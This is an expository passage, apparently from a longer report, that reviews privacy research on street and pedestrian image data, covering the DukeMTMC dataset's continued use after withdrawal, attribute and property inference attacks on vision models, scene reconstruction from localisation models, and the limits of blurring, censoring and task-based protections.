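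Harvey found that users of the Duke dataset included the surveillance companies Hikvision and SenseTime, a Chinese military university and the US Department of Homeland Security. The licence banned commercial use but not government use. After Harvey's research and an investigation by the *Financial Times*, Duke took the dataset down in April, May or June 2019 (sources differ). One of its makers apologised that June and said the project had broken the university's rules on research with human subjects.

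Researchers kept using DukeMTMC after its withdrawal. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports more than 135 papers that did so, 116 of them through derived datasets. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) sampled 20% of the papers citing the dataset or its derivatives and found 73 uses in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 365 in all if the sample is typical. They found no remaining copy of the original, but two derived datasets still contained its images. The 2025 re-identification review still lists DukeMTMC among its benchmarks, with 36,411 images.

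Peng and colleagues blame the continued use partly on the dataset makers, who never clearly told researchers to stop. A clearer notice might have persuaded some of them, but nobody can take back copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Can pedestrian data be both private and useful?

In a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Zhang and Zhao argue that existing protections either leave pedestrians exposed or make the data less useful. They ask computer vision researchers to rethink how they collect and anonymise such data, with help from experts in law and ethics. The DukeMTMC dataset supports their complaint about consent.

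*ACME* (2026) presents a dataset for teaching robots to move among pedestrians, and reports that anonymising people makes the data hard to use with off-the-shelf vision models. Each recording team followed its own ethics board's rules, so a pedestrian's protection depends on which team was filming. The teams at George Mason and Carnegie Mellon universities left people unaltered, while those in Bonn and at two other institutions masked whole bodies.

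No published reply to Zhang and Zhao seems to exist, but other papers are relevant to their hope of keeping data useful. Zou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trade-off between privacy and utility is inevitable for life-logging video, the continuous recording of someone's daily life. A paper from the same NeurIPS track calls for evidence before anyone claims to have solved the problem. Baldassini, Pistolesi and Lazzerini (2025), in *Don’t call it privacy-preserving or human-centric pose estimation*, object that researchers judge systems for estimating body posture almost entirely on accuracy and rarely measure privacy.

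The severity of the trade-off depends on the task. A person detector may work well enough if someone else's appearance replaces the pedestrian's. Re-identification can't, because the model has to match the same appearance that exposes people. Behaviour analysis falls in between. *Towards a Framework for Privacy Preserving Pedestrian Analysis* (Kunchala, 2023) replaces pedestrians with wireframe figures that keep their pose and shape, and leaves the background unchanged. The paper treats where people are at a given time, and who they are with, as sensitive. The wireframes hide faces and clothes, but footage of two figures walking side by side past the same chapel every Friday would still reveal where they were and that they were together.

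## Do models trained on the images carry the leak?

Dataset owners could withhold their images and share only a model trained on them, or only the images' features, but this often still leaks private information. Features made for one task can expose sensitive attributes that the task never used, and a trained model can expose facts about its training images as a whole.

To protect privacy, some services already have the user's phone turn a photograph into features and send only those to a company's server, which finishes the prediction. The company can still test what else the features reveal.

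### One label, many attributes

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) used "overlearning" to describe models learning to recognise attributes outside their training task. They ran two experiments on seven datasets, four of which contain images.

First, they trained models on simple tasks, such as telling men's faces from women's. They then simulated an attacker who has a model's features for a new picture but not the picture itself. The attacker also has other pictures, half as many as in the training set, labelled with the sensitive attribute. The attacker runs these through the model to get their features, then trains a small second model to predict the attribute from the features.

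| Dataset | Training task | Accuracy on the task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender | 90.4% | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | 98.8% | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | 91.4% | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| PIPA | Which person | 77.3% | Whether two heads come from the same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

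The two gender models are the clearest cases because they were trained from scratch. Gender and race were almost unrelated in the UTKFace pictures, so the attacker was learning information that the images add to the labels, which is the second term of the information formula.

Places365 is closer to street images, but its result is weaker evidence. The model started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection, and those layers may have encoded information about scenes before the model was trained to tell indoors from outdoors. The guessing rate of 1.37% is also five times the 0.27% expected from one guess among 365 equally common categories. The figures may count a picture as correct if any of five guesses is right, although Song and Shmatikov describe the baseline as guessing the most common label.

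Leaving an attribute out of the training data did not prevent the leak. Song and Shmatikov trained gender models on faces of a single race, then tested them on faces of four races. The attacker still inferred race correctly 61% to 62% of the time, almost the same as before.

They suggest that varied training data leads a model to learn general features that are useful for many tasks. The early layers of a model trained to recognise gender closely resembled those of a model trained to recognise the sensitive attribute, and the resemblance appeared soon after training began. If this explanation is right, driving data should also encourage overlearning, because it covers many streets and kinds of weather, but they did not test this.

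### Repurposing a model

In the second experiment, the attacker has the model itself and repurposes it. Song and Shmatikov kept the layers that turn pixels into features, replaced the later layers with new ones, and trained the result to predict the sensitive attribute. They used 2% to 10% as much data as the original training set, and compared the repurposed model with one trained from scratch on the same small set.

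On FaceScrub, the repurposed gender model was 7 to 15 percentage points better at recognising individuals. The gain was 2 to 4 points for scene types and up to 5 points for race. On medical records, the repurposed model was worse in three of five tests. Starting from the original model therefore helped the attacker, though sometimes only slightly.

A head start on other tasks is still a problem for an owner who promises to delete the images after training, because the model keeps part of the images' value for those tasks. Song and Shmatikov conclude that nobody can list everything a model has learned, so regulators should control how people use models instead.

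### Why censoring the features fell short

Censoring means training a model so that its features hide a chosen attribute. One method trains a second network to predict the attribute from the features, and trains the model to make that prediction fail while still doing its own task. Another adds a penalty for the amount of information the features hold about the picture and the attribute.

Song and Shmatikov tested both the rival-network method and the information penalty. On FaceScrub, the rival-network method reduced the attacker's accuracy at naming people only from 33.7% to 30.2%. They then trained another network to convert the censored features back into something like uncensored ones, which raised the attacker's accuracy to 40.4%, higher than without censoring. On PIPA, the information penalty cut accuracy on the training task from 77.3% to 29.6%, but the attacker still had 82.0% accuracy.

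The penalty worked well in one case, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such attributes. On Places365 it reduced the attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the indoor-outdoor task fell by only 1.6 points. Converting the features back raised the attacker's accuracy to just 3.1%.

Even when censoring works, it protects only attributes that the owner named in advance and has examples of in the training data. Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers exposed to anyone who has the whole model. Censoring an early layer blocked most repurposing on FaceScrub, but at the strongest setting the gender model lost 45 points of accuracy and did no better than guessing.

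Stadler and colleagues later proved that no method can fully solve this problem when a task's labels are uncertain, because features that help predict the labels must also reveal something about the image that the labels do not. Suppose annotators sometimes disagree about whether a face is smiling. Useful features have to reflect the shape of the mouth, which tells an attacker more about the picture than one annotator's yes or no. The exception is a task where the image fully determines the label, because the owner can then share only the label. Boxes around clearly visible cars come close to this.

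The proof does not show which attribute leaks, and it could be one nobody minds revealing. Stadler and colleagues therefore also tested 12 labelled attributes on a dataset of 13,143 face photographs. For each task they censored the attribute that leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case the attacker's gain on some other attribute was larger than the model's gain on its own task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

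### Large pretrained encoders

Many developers now get image features from an encoder, a large model that someone else has trained for general use. These encoders leak at least as readily as the small models of 2019. He and colleagues tested four such encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) on 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive.

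LEACE is meant to remove a sensitive attribute by adjusting the features until pictures with and without the attribute have the same average. After this adjustment, a linear attacker, which can only use a weighted sum of the features, scored 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

A toy example shows why the two attackers differ so much. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 equally often for pictures with the attribute and 0 for pictures without it. Both groups average zero, so LEACE removes nothing, and ranking pictures by this feature does no better than chance. A network that uses the feature's distance from zero separates the groups perfectly.

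Removing the attribute also made diagnosis less accurate. In the chest X-ray case described earlier, LEACE reduced a linear model's score at detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker's score at detecting chest tubes fell only from 0.870 to 0.771. He and colleagues then equalised the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, which raised the linear model's score to 0.865 and left the attack about as strong. Another method, proposed for X-ray features, made the attack stronger than it was with no protection. Against attackers who use neural networks, He and colleagues advise finding a better eraser or restricting who gets the features.

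Encoders differ widely in how much they reveal. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier predicted a patient's sex from the features of five encoders, none of which was trained to predict sex. Its accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, ranged from 68% to 95% depending on the encoder. The encoders ranked differently on how easily an attacker could match scans of the same person, so an encoder that does well on one privacy test may do badly on another.

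### When an attribute leaves little trace

Features can also reveal image details that people would not see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) predicted the camera's make, the aperture and the JPEG compression settings from encoders' features. A camera's make does not identify its owner, but it could help an attacker sort a mixed collection of images by device.

Stojnić and colleagues attribute this leak to correlations in the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to use longer focal lengths than photographs of building plots, so focal length helps a model guess the subject. To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs so that each category tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied how closely settings matched categories. When the settings were random, the trained model's features predicted them at close to chance. The closer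 the match, the better the features predicted the settings, as well as the camera's make and aperture.

This suggests that models leak little about attributes unrelated to their training task. The 2019 face experiments are a counterexample, since race leaked although it was almost unrelated to gender. This is possibly because a gender model has to use the same parts of the face that differ between races, whereas a model can ignore JPEG traces without performing worse. Weather and buildings in a car-detection dataset probably leak more than JPEG traces but less than race did, though none of these studies tested them.

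Randomly changing colours, blurring images and removing colour during training also greatly reduced the camera traces. DINOv2, which was trained with all three, is among the encoders least sensitive to them. An extra layer trained to hide JPEG settings weakened other camera traces too, rather than strengthening them as in the whack-a-mole effect.

### Learning the mix of the training set

Property inference means learning a fact about the whole training set from the trained model, such as what share of the images came from one city. The attacker trains similar models on known mixtures and checks which ones the target model resembles. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) describes it as a game in which the owner trains a model on one of two mixtures and the attacker tries to identify which.

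Suppose a company offers a car detector, and a rival wants to know whether 20% or 50% of its training images came from Munich. The figures here are invented, but the procedure is one that Suri and Evans tested:

1. The rival collects its own labelled street images from Munich and elsewhere.
2. It trains 50 detectors on sets with 20% Munich images and 50 on sets of the same size with 50%.
3. It tests all 100 on the same new pictures of Munich. The first group averages 80% accuracy and the second 84%, and a cut-off of 82% puts 40 detectors from each group on the correct side.
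4. It runs the company's detector on the same pictures. The detector scores 85%, so the rival concludes that the share was 50%.

If both shares were equally likely to begin with, the attacker will be right about 80% of the time. The attacker only needs to send images to the model and see its outputs.

In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported a stronger attack of this kind on face photographs. They compared the confidence scores of a smile detector with those of their own models, and could tell with 89.6% accuracy whether women made up 50% or 20% of its training pictures. Earlier attacks that also used only queries reached at most 57.6%. Accuracy varies with the model's task and the property being inferred. For a model that detects open mouths, the new attack inferred the share of people with wavy hair with only 56.8% accuracy, while an attack that read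 the model's weights reached 92.0%.

Suri and Evans convert such accuracies into the number of random training images that would reveal as much. If ω is the accuracy and the two shares are 20% and 50%, the number is

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(0.625),

where 0.625 is 0.5/0.8, the ratio of the shares of pictures without the property. For ω = 0.896, n is 2.1. Most of their own attacks were worth fewer than two images by this measure, which makes the danger look slight. But the formula gives the smallest number that could possibly suffice. Someone who just counted the women in a random sample would need about 15 images to do as well as the 2022 attack. Even 15 images give only a rough idea of a set of thousands.

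Some models reveal much more. Suri and Evans also used hundreds of their own models to estimate the share directly from a model's weights. The typical error in the share of women was about 3 percentage points for a model that predicted age from hand X-rays and about 17 points for the smile detector.

Careless experiments can exaggerate the risk. On census data, one attack was 97% accurate when the attacker's data overlapped with the owner's. Its accuracy fell to 62% once Suri and Evans removed the overlap and matched the training set sizes. None of these tests used street images, so the Munich example shows only how an attack would work.

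*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it concerns a whole dataset, not a person. It makes an exception for training spread over many devices, where one phone's data may describe only its owner. The argument is sound for individuals, but it leaves out group privacy and trade secrets. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a variant of property inference that tests whether a group appeared in the training data. Applied to places, it could reveal that a company had filmed somewhere it wanted to keep secret or had promised to avoid.

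Suri and colleagues found that adding noise during training gave little protection. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, so it does not hide a proportion that depends on thousands of records. Resampling the training data to a different mixture often worked, but only if the owner knew which property to hide. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) finds the same weakness in two earlier proposals. Image generators are open to a more direct version of the attack. *PriSampler* (2023) describes estimating the proportion of a property from the generated pictures alone.

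### A localisation model that gives away the room

Some models have to learn a particular place to work. Scene coordinate regression, for example, locates a camera, such as one on a robot or augmented-reality glasses. For each part of an image, the model predicts the matching point in the three-dimensional scene, and software calculates the camera's position from those points. Because the model stores no images or explicit map, several researchers had described the method as privacy-preserving.

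*Seeing Through the Weights* (Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues, June 2026) showed that this was wrong. The researchers gave such models ordinary photographs unrelated to the scene. For any picture, a model outputs points in the scene it was trained on, and although individual points are unreliable, they tend to fall on or near real surfaces. They divided space into small cubes, 2 cm wide for indoor scenes, and added up the points in each cube over many pictures. The cubes that kept accumulating points traced out the walls and furniture.

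The tests covered three levels of access to ACE, a widely used model of this type, trained on seven indoor scenes. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number out of 100, and here a point counts as correct if it is within 5 cm.

| What the attacker can use | How it helps | Average F1 at 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that return 3D points | Adding up the answers | 82.8 |
| Features sent to the model as well | Discarding answers that change when the features change slightly | 89.6 |
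| The model's weights as well | Adjusting the features until the answers become stable | 94.2 |

The scores compare the attack's output with the points the model gives for its own training images, not with the actual room, so they measure how much of what the model learned the attack recovers. Nasypanyi and colleagues also produced colour pictures of the scenes from new viewpoints. These were recognisable but poor, with a typical error of about 18% of the brightness range.

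Outdoor scenes leaked less. With full access and a looser margin of 30 cm, ACE scored 85.9 on five outdoor scenes, and three other designs scored between 63 and 67. Models that were worse at locating the camera also leaked less. Querying with computer-generated patterns worked badly, but a few hundred natural photographs were enough for a good reconstruction with access to features or weights. The researchers have not yet tested services that return only the camera's position.

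This leak differs from overlearning because the model has to learn the shape of the scene to do its job. Censoring that shape would break the model, so an owner who wants to keep a building's layout private has to control access to the model as strictly as access to the photographs.

### What each attack needs

Attribute inference from features concerns a new image, property inference concerns the whole collection, and the localisation attack rebuilds a place from many answers, so none of them recovers a particular training image. Two other attacks do target single training images. Membership inference tests whether a given image was in the training set, and reconstruction tries to recover the image itself.

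| Attack | Least access needed | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an attribute of a new picture | The picture's features, and a way to compute features for other pictures | Pictures with the attribute labelled |
| Repurposing a model | The weights of its feature layers | A small labelled set for the new task |
| Property inference | Queries | Similar images, and many models trained on known mixtures |
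| Reconstructing a scene | Queries that return 3D points | Unrelated photographs |
| Membership inference | Queries | The image in question |

Membership inference works best on models that are much more accurate on their training images than on new ones. Jegorova and colleagues report success rates above 70% when the two accuracies differ by more than 12 points, and up to 100% when they differ by more than 25. Closing that gap helps protect individual training images, but it may not prevent overlearning, which appears even in models that work well on new images.

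A car detector that runs on the owner's server and returns only boxes exposes neither features nor weights, so its main risks are property and membership inference. An attacker might also train a copy on the detector's outputs. Jegorova and colleagues describe copies that matched the original's behaviour at least 93.7% of the time. Because such a copy learns from the attacker's own pictures, though, it may not inherit everything the original learned from the private ones. Publishing the weights, or storing features for other teams to reuse, removes most of this protection.

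## Why must a privacy assessment cover every task that shares the images?

A privacy check made for one task does not carry over to others. The publisher usually either hides some of the parts of each image that the task's model doesn't need, or tests what the model's outputs and features reveal. Both results depend on the task, and whoever holds the images can use them for a different one.

The reasoning goes wrong like this:

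1. A publisher collects street images for lane marking and finds that the model ignores the buildings.
2. The publisher decides that the buildings are harmless and leaves them in.
3. A recipient runs a different model on the images, one that recognises places.
4. The buildings that the lane model ignored now give away the location.

The mistake is in step 2. That the lane model ignores buildings is a fact about the model, not about the pictures.

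### Ten tasks on the same driving images

Yu and colleagues designed BDD100K for ten tasks, and the cues that one task ignores are often ones another must learn. The table shows six of these tasks.

| Task | What the model has to learn | What a check for this task alone might dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Boxes around ten kinds of object | Weather, buildings |
| Lane marking | Painted lines, kerbs and crossings | Buildings, people |
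| Image tagging | Six weather conditions, six scene types, three times of day | Clothing, individual buildings |
| Semantic segmentation | The class of every pixel, including buildings, plants and signs | Weather, time of day |
| Object tracking | Which person or car is the same from frame to frame | Buildings, weather |
| Imitation learning | What the driver did next | Clothing, shop signs |

Drawing a box around a car doesn't require knowing the weather, but every image also has a weather label. Buildings are irrelevant to lane marking, but segmentation models have to outline them, and buildings are among the most useful cues for geolocation. Clothes don't matter for detecting people, but a tracker needs them to tell one pedestrian from another.

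A publisher who wanted one shared copy to serve all ten tasks could hide only what none of them needs. The tasks need weather, buildings, plants, road layout and clothing, which leaves little to hide except faces, number plates and the wording on signs. That is close to what publishers already blur, and in driving images this kind of blurring left most pictures nearly as easy to locate as before.

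Information that seems irrelevant to a task can still be needed to train a model for it. Yu and colleagues trained an object detector on 30,000 daytime images, and it scored 30.6 out of 100 on other daytime images but only 23.6 on images from other times of day. A detector never has to report the time of day, but the people who train it need to know the time to choose a balanced set of images.

It is also normal to reuse such data across tasks. The lane-marking and drivable-area tasks share 70,000 training images. When Yu and colleagues added the 70,000 object-detection images to the 7,000 they had for outlining individual objects, the score on outlining, the harder task, rose from 21.8 to 24.5. A recipient therefore has an ordinary engineering reason to combine tasks.

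A publisher who checked all ten tasks could still overlook place recognition, which is not one of them. Anyone could use the clips' GPS recordings as labels to train a model that locates new frames. The official task list is therefore only a starting point for an assessment.

### Two safe releases can be unsafe together

A publisher could prepare a separate copy of the images for each task, hiding everything that task doesn't need, instead of releasing one shared copy. Even if each copy passes its own privacy check, combining them could still expose people.

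In the simplest example, S is a secret bit, 0 or 1, such as whether a driver visited a certain clinic. R is the result of a fair coin toss, also 0 or 1. The publisher releases R in one file and R xor S in another, where xor gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

| Secret S | Coin R | First file (R) | Second file (R xor S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
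| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first file is a coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the secret S. The second is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever S is, so it reveals nothing either. But anyone with both files can recover S by comparing the two bits. If they match, S is 0, and if they differ, S is 1. In the notation used earlier, I(S;R) = 0 and I(S; R xor S) = 0, but the two files together carry one bit about S, which is all the information in it.

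The example is artificial, since somebody had to build the second file from the first, but it proves that separate releases can together reveal more than the sum of their individual leakages. That sum is a safe upper limit only if the releases are independent of each other for any given value of S. Two edited copies rarely are, because they come from the same photograph.

Suppose a publisher has an image of a woman in a nurse's uniform outside a clinic. One team wants to detect pedestrians, so the publisher blurs the background and leaves the people sharp. Another team wants to segment the road, so the publisher removes the people and leaves the background sharp. The first copy shows a nurse in a place that is hard to identify, and the second shows the clinic with nobody outside.

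The table shows what this process does to one row of six pixels. The person covers the third and fourth pixels, and "blurring" here means replacing the background with its average brightness.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 10 | 20 | 200 | 210 | 30 | 40 |
| Copy for pedestrian detection | 25 | 25 | 200 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Copy for road segmentation | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
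| The two combined | 10 | 20 | 200 | 210 | 30 | 40 |

The attacker takes the person's pixels from one copy and the rest from the other, which restores the original exactly. In symbols, if m is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, then

original = m × (pedestrian copy) + (1 − m) × (road copy).

The attacker can find m by looking for the hole in the road copy or the sharp area in the pedestrian copy. The pedestrian boxes in the labels also show where to look.

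In practice, the combined picture may be imperfect. If the publisher cut a wide margin around each person in the road copy, the picture will have a blurry outline around them. Anything hidden in both copies stays hidden, such as a face that the publisher blurred both times. The attacker also has to work out which two files came from the same frame. Renaming the files may not prevent this, because a blurred background keeps its broad pattern of light and dark, which should be enough to match it with the sharp version.

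Both checks were reasonable, since the pedestrian copy did hide the place and the road copy did hide the people. But the connection between the people and the place leaked, and neither team's check covered that.

A publisher with ten task-specific copies can test all ten together instead of testing each of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. An attacker can always ignore a file, so extra files never weaken the best possible attack. The single test therefore covers the smaller combinations, provided the simulated attacker is strong enough to use all ten copies. It cannot cover images that somebody else might release later.

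### Protection that stops one task but not another

Research on "unlearnable" images includes measured examples of protection that fails when the task changes. The owner of a photograph adds noise too faint for people to notice, designed so that a model trained on the picture learns very little from it. Most of this work has tested image classification, where a model chooses one label for the whole picture.

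Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that protective noise works well on the kind of task it was designed for. On one standard set of small pictures, a classifier reached 94% accuracy when trained on the originals and 27% when trained on pictures with one kind of protective noise. But when they applied such noise to Taskonomy, a collection of indoor pictures with labels for many tasks, models trained on the protected pictures did nearly as well on tasks such as segmentation as models trained on the originals. Ye and colleagues argue that this matters because nobody knows what the data will be used to train once it is public.

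Protecting images against more tasks helps only partly. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an earlier method, UnSeg, trained to block three tasks: segmentation, object detection and estimating body posture. On Taskonomy, it cut the segmentation score from 41.1 to 9.2. Accuracy at recognising the type of scene, which was not one of the three tasks, fell only from 71.0% to 61.9%. A publisher who checked only segmentation would have thought the images were well protected.

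Qu and colleagues then trained their own generator to do well on tasks held back during each training step. It reduced scene recognition to 33.0%, although it was again not trained on that task. Protection can therefore extend to new tasks to some degree, but a model could still learn a good deal about the scenes.

This kind of noise also has limited privacy value because it interferes with training but leaves the picture looking normal, so a person can still read it. It is not designed to stop a vision-language model that has already been trained, which can process the picture without further training.

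### One protection for several video tasks

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) warn in *Privacy Beyond Pixels* that stored video features can reveal skin colour, gender and clothing. They tried to protect these features once for all the tasks that reuse them, instead of separately for each task.

They took a large video encoder and left it unchanged. On top of it they added a small module that rewrites each clip's features before anyone stores them. Three pressures shape the module during training:

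- **Privacy:** The researchers pick two frames from the same clip, turn each into a motionless clip, and compute features for both. The module learns to make the two sets of features less alike. Skin colour and clothing stay the same from frame to frame, so this pushes them out without anyone having to label them.
- **Utility:** The features must still work for recognising actions, finding when an action happens in a long video, and detecting anomalies in surveillance footage.
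- **Consistency:** The module pays a penalty for moving the features far from their original values, which should keep them useful for tasks that were not part of the training.

To measure leakage, the researchers trained a classifier to predict sensitive attributes from the features and scored it from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more leakage. The table gives the results for I3D, an older encoder, and for blurring the people in the video.

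| | Unprotected | With the module | People blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes (lower is more private) | 63.6 | 41.1 | 58.7 |
| Action recognition | 90.3 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Action detection | 25.3 | 24.9 | 17.7 |
| Anomaly detection in surveillance video | 77.7 | 75.7 | 75.7 |

The leakage score fell by 35%, while performance on the three tasks dropped only slightly. The module outperformed blurring on almost every measure but tied with it on anomaly detection. The leakage score fell by about 29% on two newer encoders.

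The 35% is the fall in the score, not the share of what an attacker can learn that the module removed. The researchers also tested VideoMAE-B, one of the newer encoders, on action videos with their own privacy labels. The leakage score fell from 76.4 to 70.5, where random guessing scores 58.3. The attacker's advantage over guessing shrank from 18.1 points to 12.2, so about two thirds of it remained.

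The main test covered seven attributes:

- skin colour
- gender
- whether the whole face is visible
- whether part of the face is visible
- partial nudity
- personal relationships
- social relationships

The seven attributes come from the 68 that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz listed. They leave out location, weather, religion and occupation, as well as clothing, which Fioresi and colleagues name as something that features reveal. The module might also weaken traces of the location, since the background usually stays the same between two frames of a clip, but this is untested.

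The set of tasks is also limited, since all of them use a single summary of the clip. An extra test on finding similar videos went well too. Fioresi and colleagues leave segmentation and captioning, which need separate features for each part of the picture, for future work. Success on new tasks also depended on the training videos. When the researchers trained the module only to recognise household activities, using a small set of videos of older people at home, the action detection score dropped from 60.8 to 41.3.

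The results for gait, the way a person walks, show why it is hard to protect features for every task at once. Fioresi and colleagues tested whether features could match walking videos of the same person in a dataset of 124 people. Unprotected features found the right person 69.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% with the module. Removing the consistency penalty lowered the figure to 26.7%, but it also cut the score for action detection, a task not used in this module's training, from 60.8 to 3.8. So the penalty that kept the features useful for a new task also kept them useful for identifying people by their walk.

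Fioresi and colleagues also attacked their own module. An attacker who saw only examples of features before and after protection could not recover the private attributes. An attacker with full access to the module could undo about half of the protection, raising the leakage score on the action videos from 70.5 to 73.7. They consider full access unrealistic. That may be right for a company that keeps the module on its own servers, but less so for one that gives it to partners to process their own footage.

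### Similar accuracy, different contents

A task score can also help a publisher find out what a protected image still contains. In August 2026, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, objected that researchers usually judge protected images by classification alone. They tested blurring, shuffled pixels and several kinds of image scrambling with a secret key, training new models on the altered images for three tasks:

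- **Classification:** name the animal in the picture, out of 15 species.
- **Angle prediction:** given two rotated copies of a picture, work out the angle between them.
- **Jigsaw solving:** put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order.

Images that gave similar classification accuracy could give very different results on the other tasks. On unaltered images, the classifier was right 87% of the time and the angle model was off by 2.5° on average, compared with 90° for guessing. Under heavy blur, accuracy on species was still 57%, compared with 7% for guessing. As blur increased, classification got worse sooner than angle prediction, because the broad shapes that show which way up a picture is survive blurring. Moving small blocks around harmed both tasks more than moving large blocks, which keeps more of the layout.

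Ranke and colleagues measured utility, so a high score meant that the protected pictures were still useful for training a model. For privacy, a high score on a task that nobody intended to allow is a problem, because it shows that a model can still extract the information needed for that task. A publisher who checks only classification would know that the species can still be identified, but not whether the layout can be recovered. In a street image, the layout includes the skyline and the shape of the junction, which can help someone locate the street.

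When Ranke and colleagues shuffled the pixels inside each block in a new random order every time, the model could barely solve jigsaw puzzles whose pieces were no larger than the blocks. When they used one fixed secret order, the model solved many of the puzzles by picking up regular patterns that the order created. Its accuracy fell towards chance when they changed the order. Other researchers have used jigsaw solvers to reconstruct original pictures from scrambled blocks, so the ability to solve these puzzles can be used to test whether images remain useful or to attack their privacy. Ranke and colleagues suggest treating a high score as a possible sign of leakage.

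The study is limited as evidence about privacy because its pictures show animals and none of its tasks involves predicting a sensitive attribute. The researchers also did not check whether scores on the three quick tasks predict results on full tasks such as detection or segmentation, though they name this check as the next step. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since a larger model with more data might succeed where this one failed.

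### Would it be better to control the purpose?

Nobody can test every task, and a list of sensitive attributes will always be incomplete. Stadler and colleagues say it is infeasible to know every attribute that a task's label might reveal. They suggest testing for those attributes that people consider particularly sensitive and telling those affected the results.

Testing a short list of attributes proves little about the rest. Suppose a publisher tests seven attributes, chosen at random from all those an attacker might want, and none of them leaks. The publisher can then be 95% confident only that no more than about 35% of all the attributes leak, because if 35% did, seven random picks would still miss every leaking one about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that 35% limit to 5% would take 59 tests with no leaks. Real lists aren't random either, and an attacker can choose an attribute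 that isn't on them. Each test also takes computing time. Ranke and colleagues' three small tasks took almost 12 hours for each setting of each protection.

Alternatively, the publisher can control what recipients do with the images and so consider only one task. Data protection law has a similar principle, that personal data should be used only for the purpose for which it was collected. Protection for a single task can also be much stricter. The 2023 survey *Visual Content Privacy Protection* describes methods that remove nearly everything except the information one task needs. The result reveals little to a person and is of little use to models built for other tasks.

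The strongest example of such control is a method from *Task-Oriented Training Data Privacy Protection for Cloud-based Model Training* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) for people who upload pictures to a cloud service to train a model. It is designed to let the service train only the model the user asked for. For example, a user might allow a model that recognises smiles but not one that recognises gender. The method adds noise to each picture that hides its content from people but keeps its features close to the original. It also controls how the noise relates to the labels, so that a model learns properly for the permitted task and learns the wrong thing for a forbidden one.

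The protected pictures scored 0.028 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, so they look almost entirely different. The method prevented unauthorised training in 100% of the tests, and accuracy on the permitted task fell by about 1.8%. Most of the removal methods described so far protected less or reduced accuracy more.

The 100% applies only to the forbidden tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, so untested tasks are again a problem. In experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues, noise designed around one set of labels often failed to affect other tasks, which is a reason for caution. Neither group tested this method, so its performance on new tasks is unknown.

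The method is also designed to prevent training, but an attacker may not need to train a model on the protected pictures. Since the features stay close to the originals, someone with a ready-made model might still infer attributes from them. The noise would make this harder for any model that relies on the normal appearance of a picture, but the reported success rate is for preventing training.

If the user later wants to allow a second task, releasing a second copy of the same pictures with different noise would bring back the two-copies problem. If the two sets of noise are unrelated, averaging the copies halves the variance of the noise, and more copies would reduce it further. The user would need a single copy that permits both tasks, and would have to make sure that the provider had not kept the first copy.

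Other forms of control have similar gaps. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) recodes data so that one authorised model can process it and others cannot. Its formal definition counts only models trained on the same dataset as unauthorised, so it does not cover a general vision-language model trained on other data. *From See to Shield* (2025) encrypts the sensitive parts of an image and attaches the access rules to the data, because ordinary access controls stop working once someone copies a file elsewhere. This protects only what its detector recognises as sensitive, so a detector that looks for faces and documents would leave a distinctive roof unencrypted.

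A licence gives the owner even less control once people can download the images, as surveillance companies' use of DukeMTMC showed. The owner has the most control when the images never leave its servers and recipients get only the outputs of a particular task, such as boxes around cars. The owner then knows every task, can refuse new ones, and can check each output against earlier ones. An assessment limited to those tasks is reasonable as long as it considers their outputs together. Once recipients have the images or their features, the owner no longer knows every task, so the assessment has to start from the sensitive attributes instead.

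Testing by attribute makes the work manageable, although the list of attributes may still be incomplete. A publisher can check whether anyone could work out a location, a religion or a workplace from everything released so far, without having to predict the attacker's task. The result applies to any task that relies on the same information, but only against attackers no stronger than those in the test. Limiting the purposes for which the images may be used can then reduce the risk from attributes that nobody thought to test.

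## Can the unneeded cues be removed?

Editing can remove some of the cues that a training task doesn't need, but none of the methods below reliably hides the location of a driving image. In the most relevant test, Jin and colleagues tried the photo-editing system VeilLens on their 500 Cityscapes images. The edits cut the share of images that Gemini 3.1 Pro located to within 0.5 km from 40.2% to 14.6%, but the model still located 36.4% of the edited images to within 10 km.

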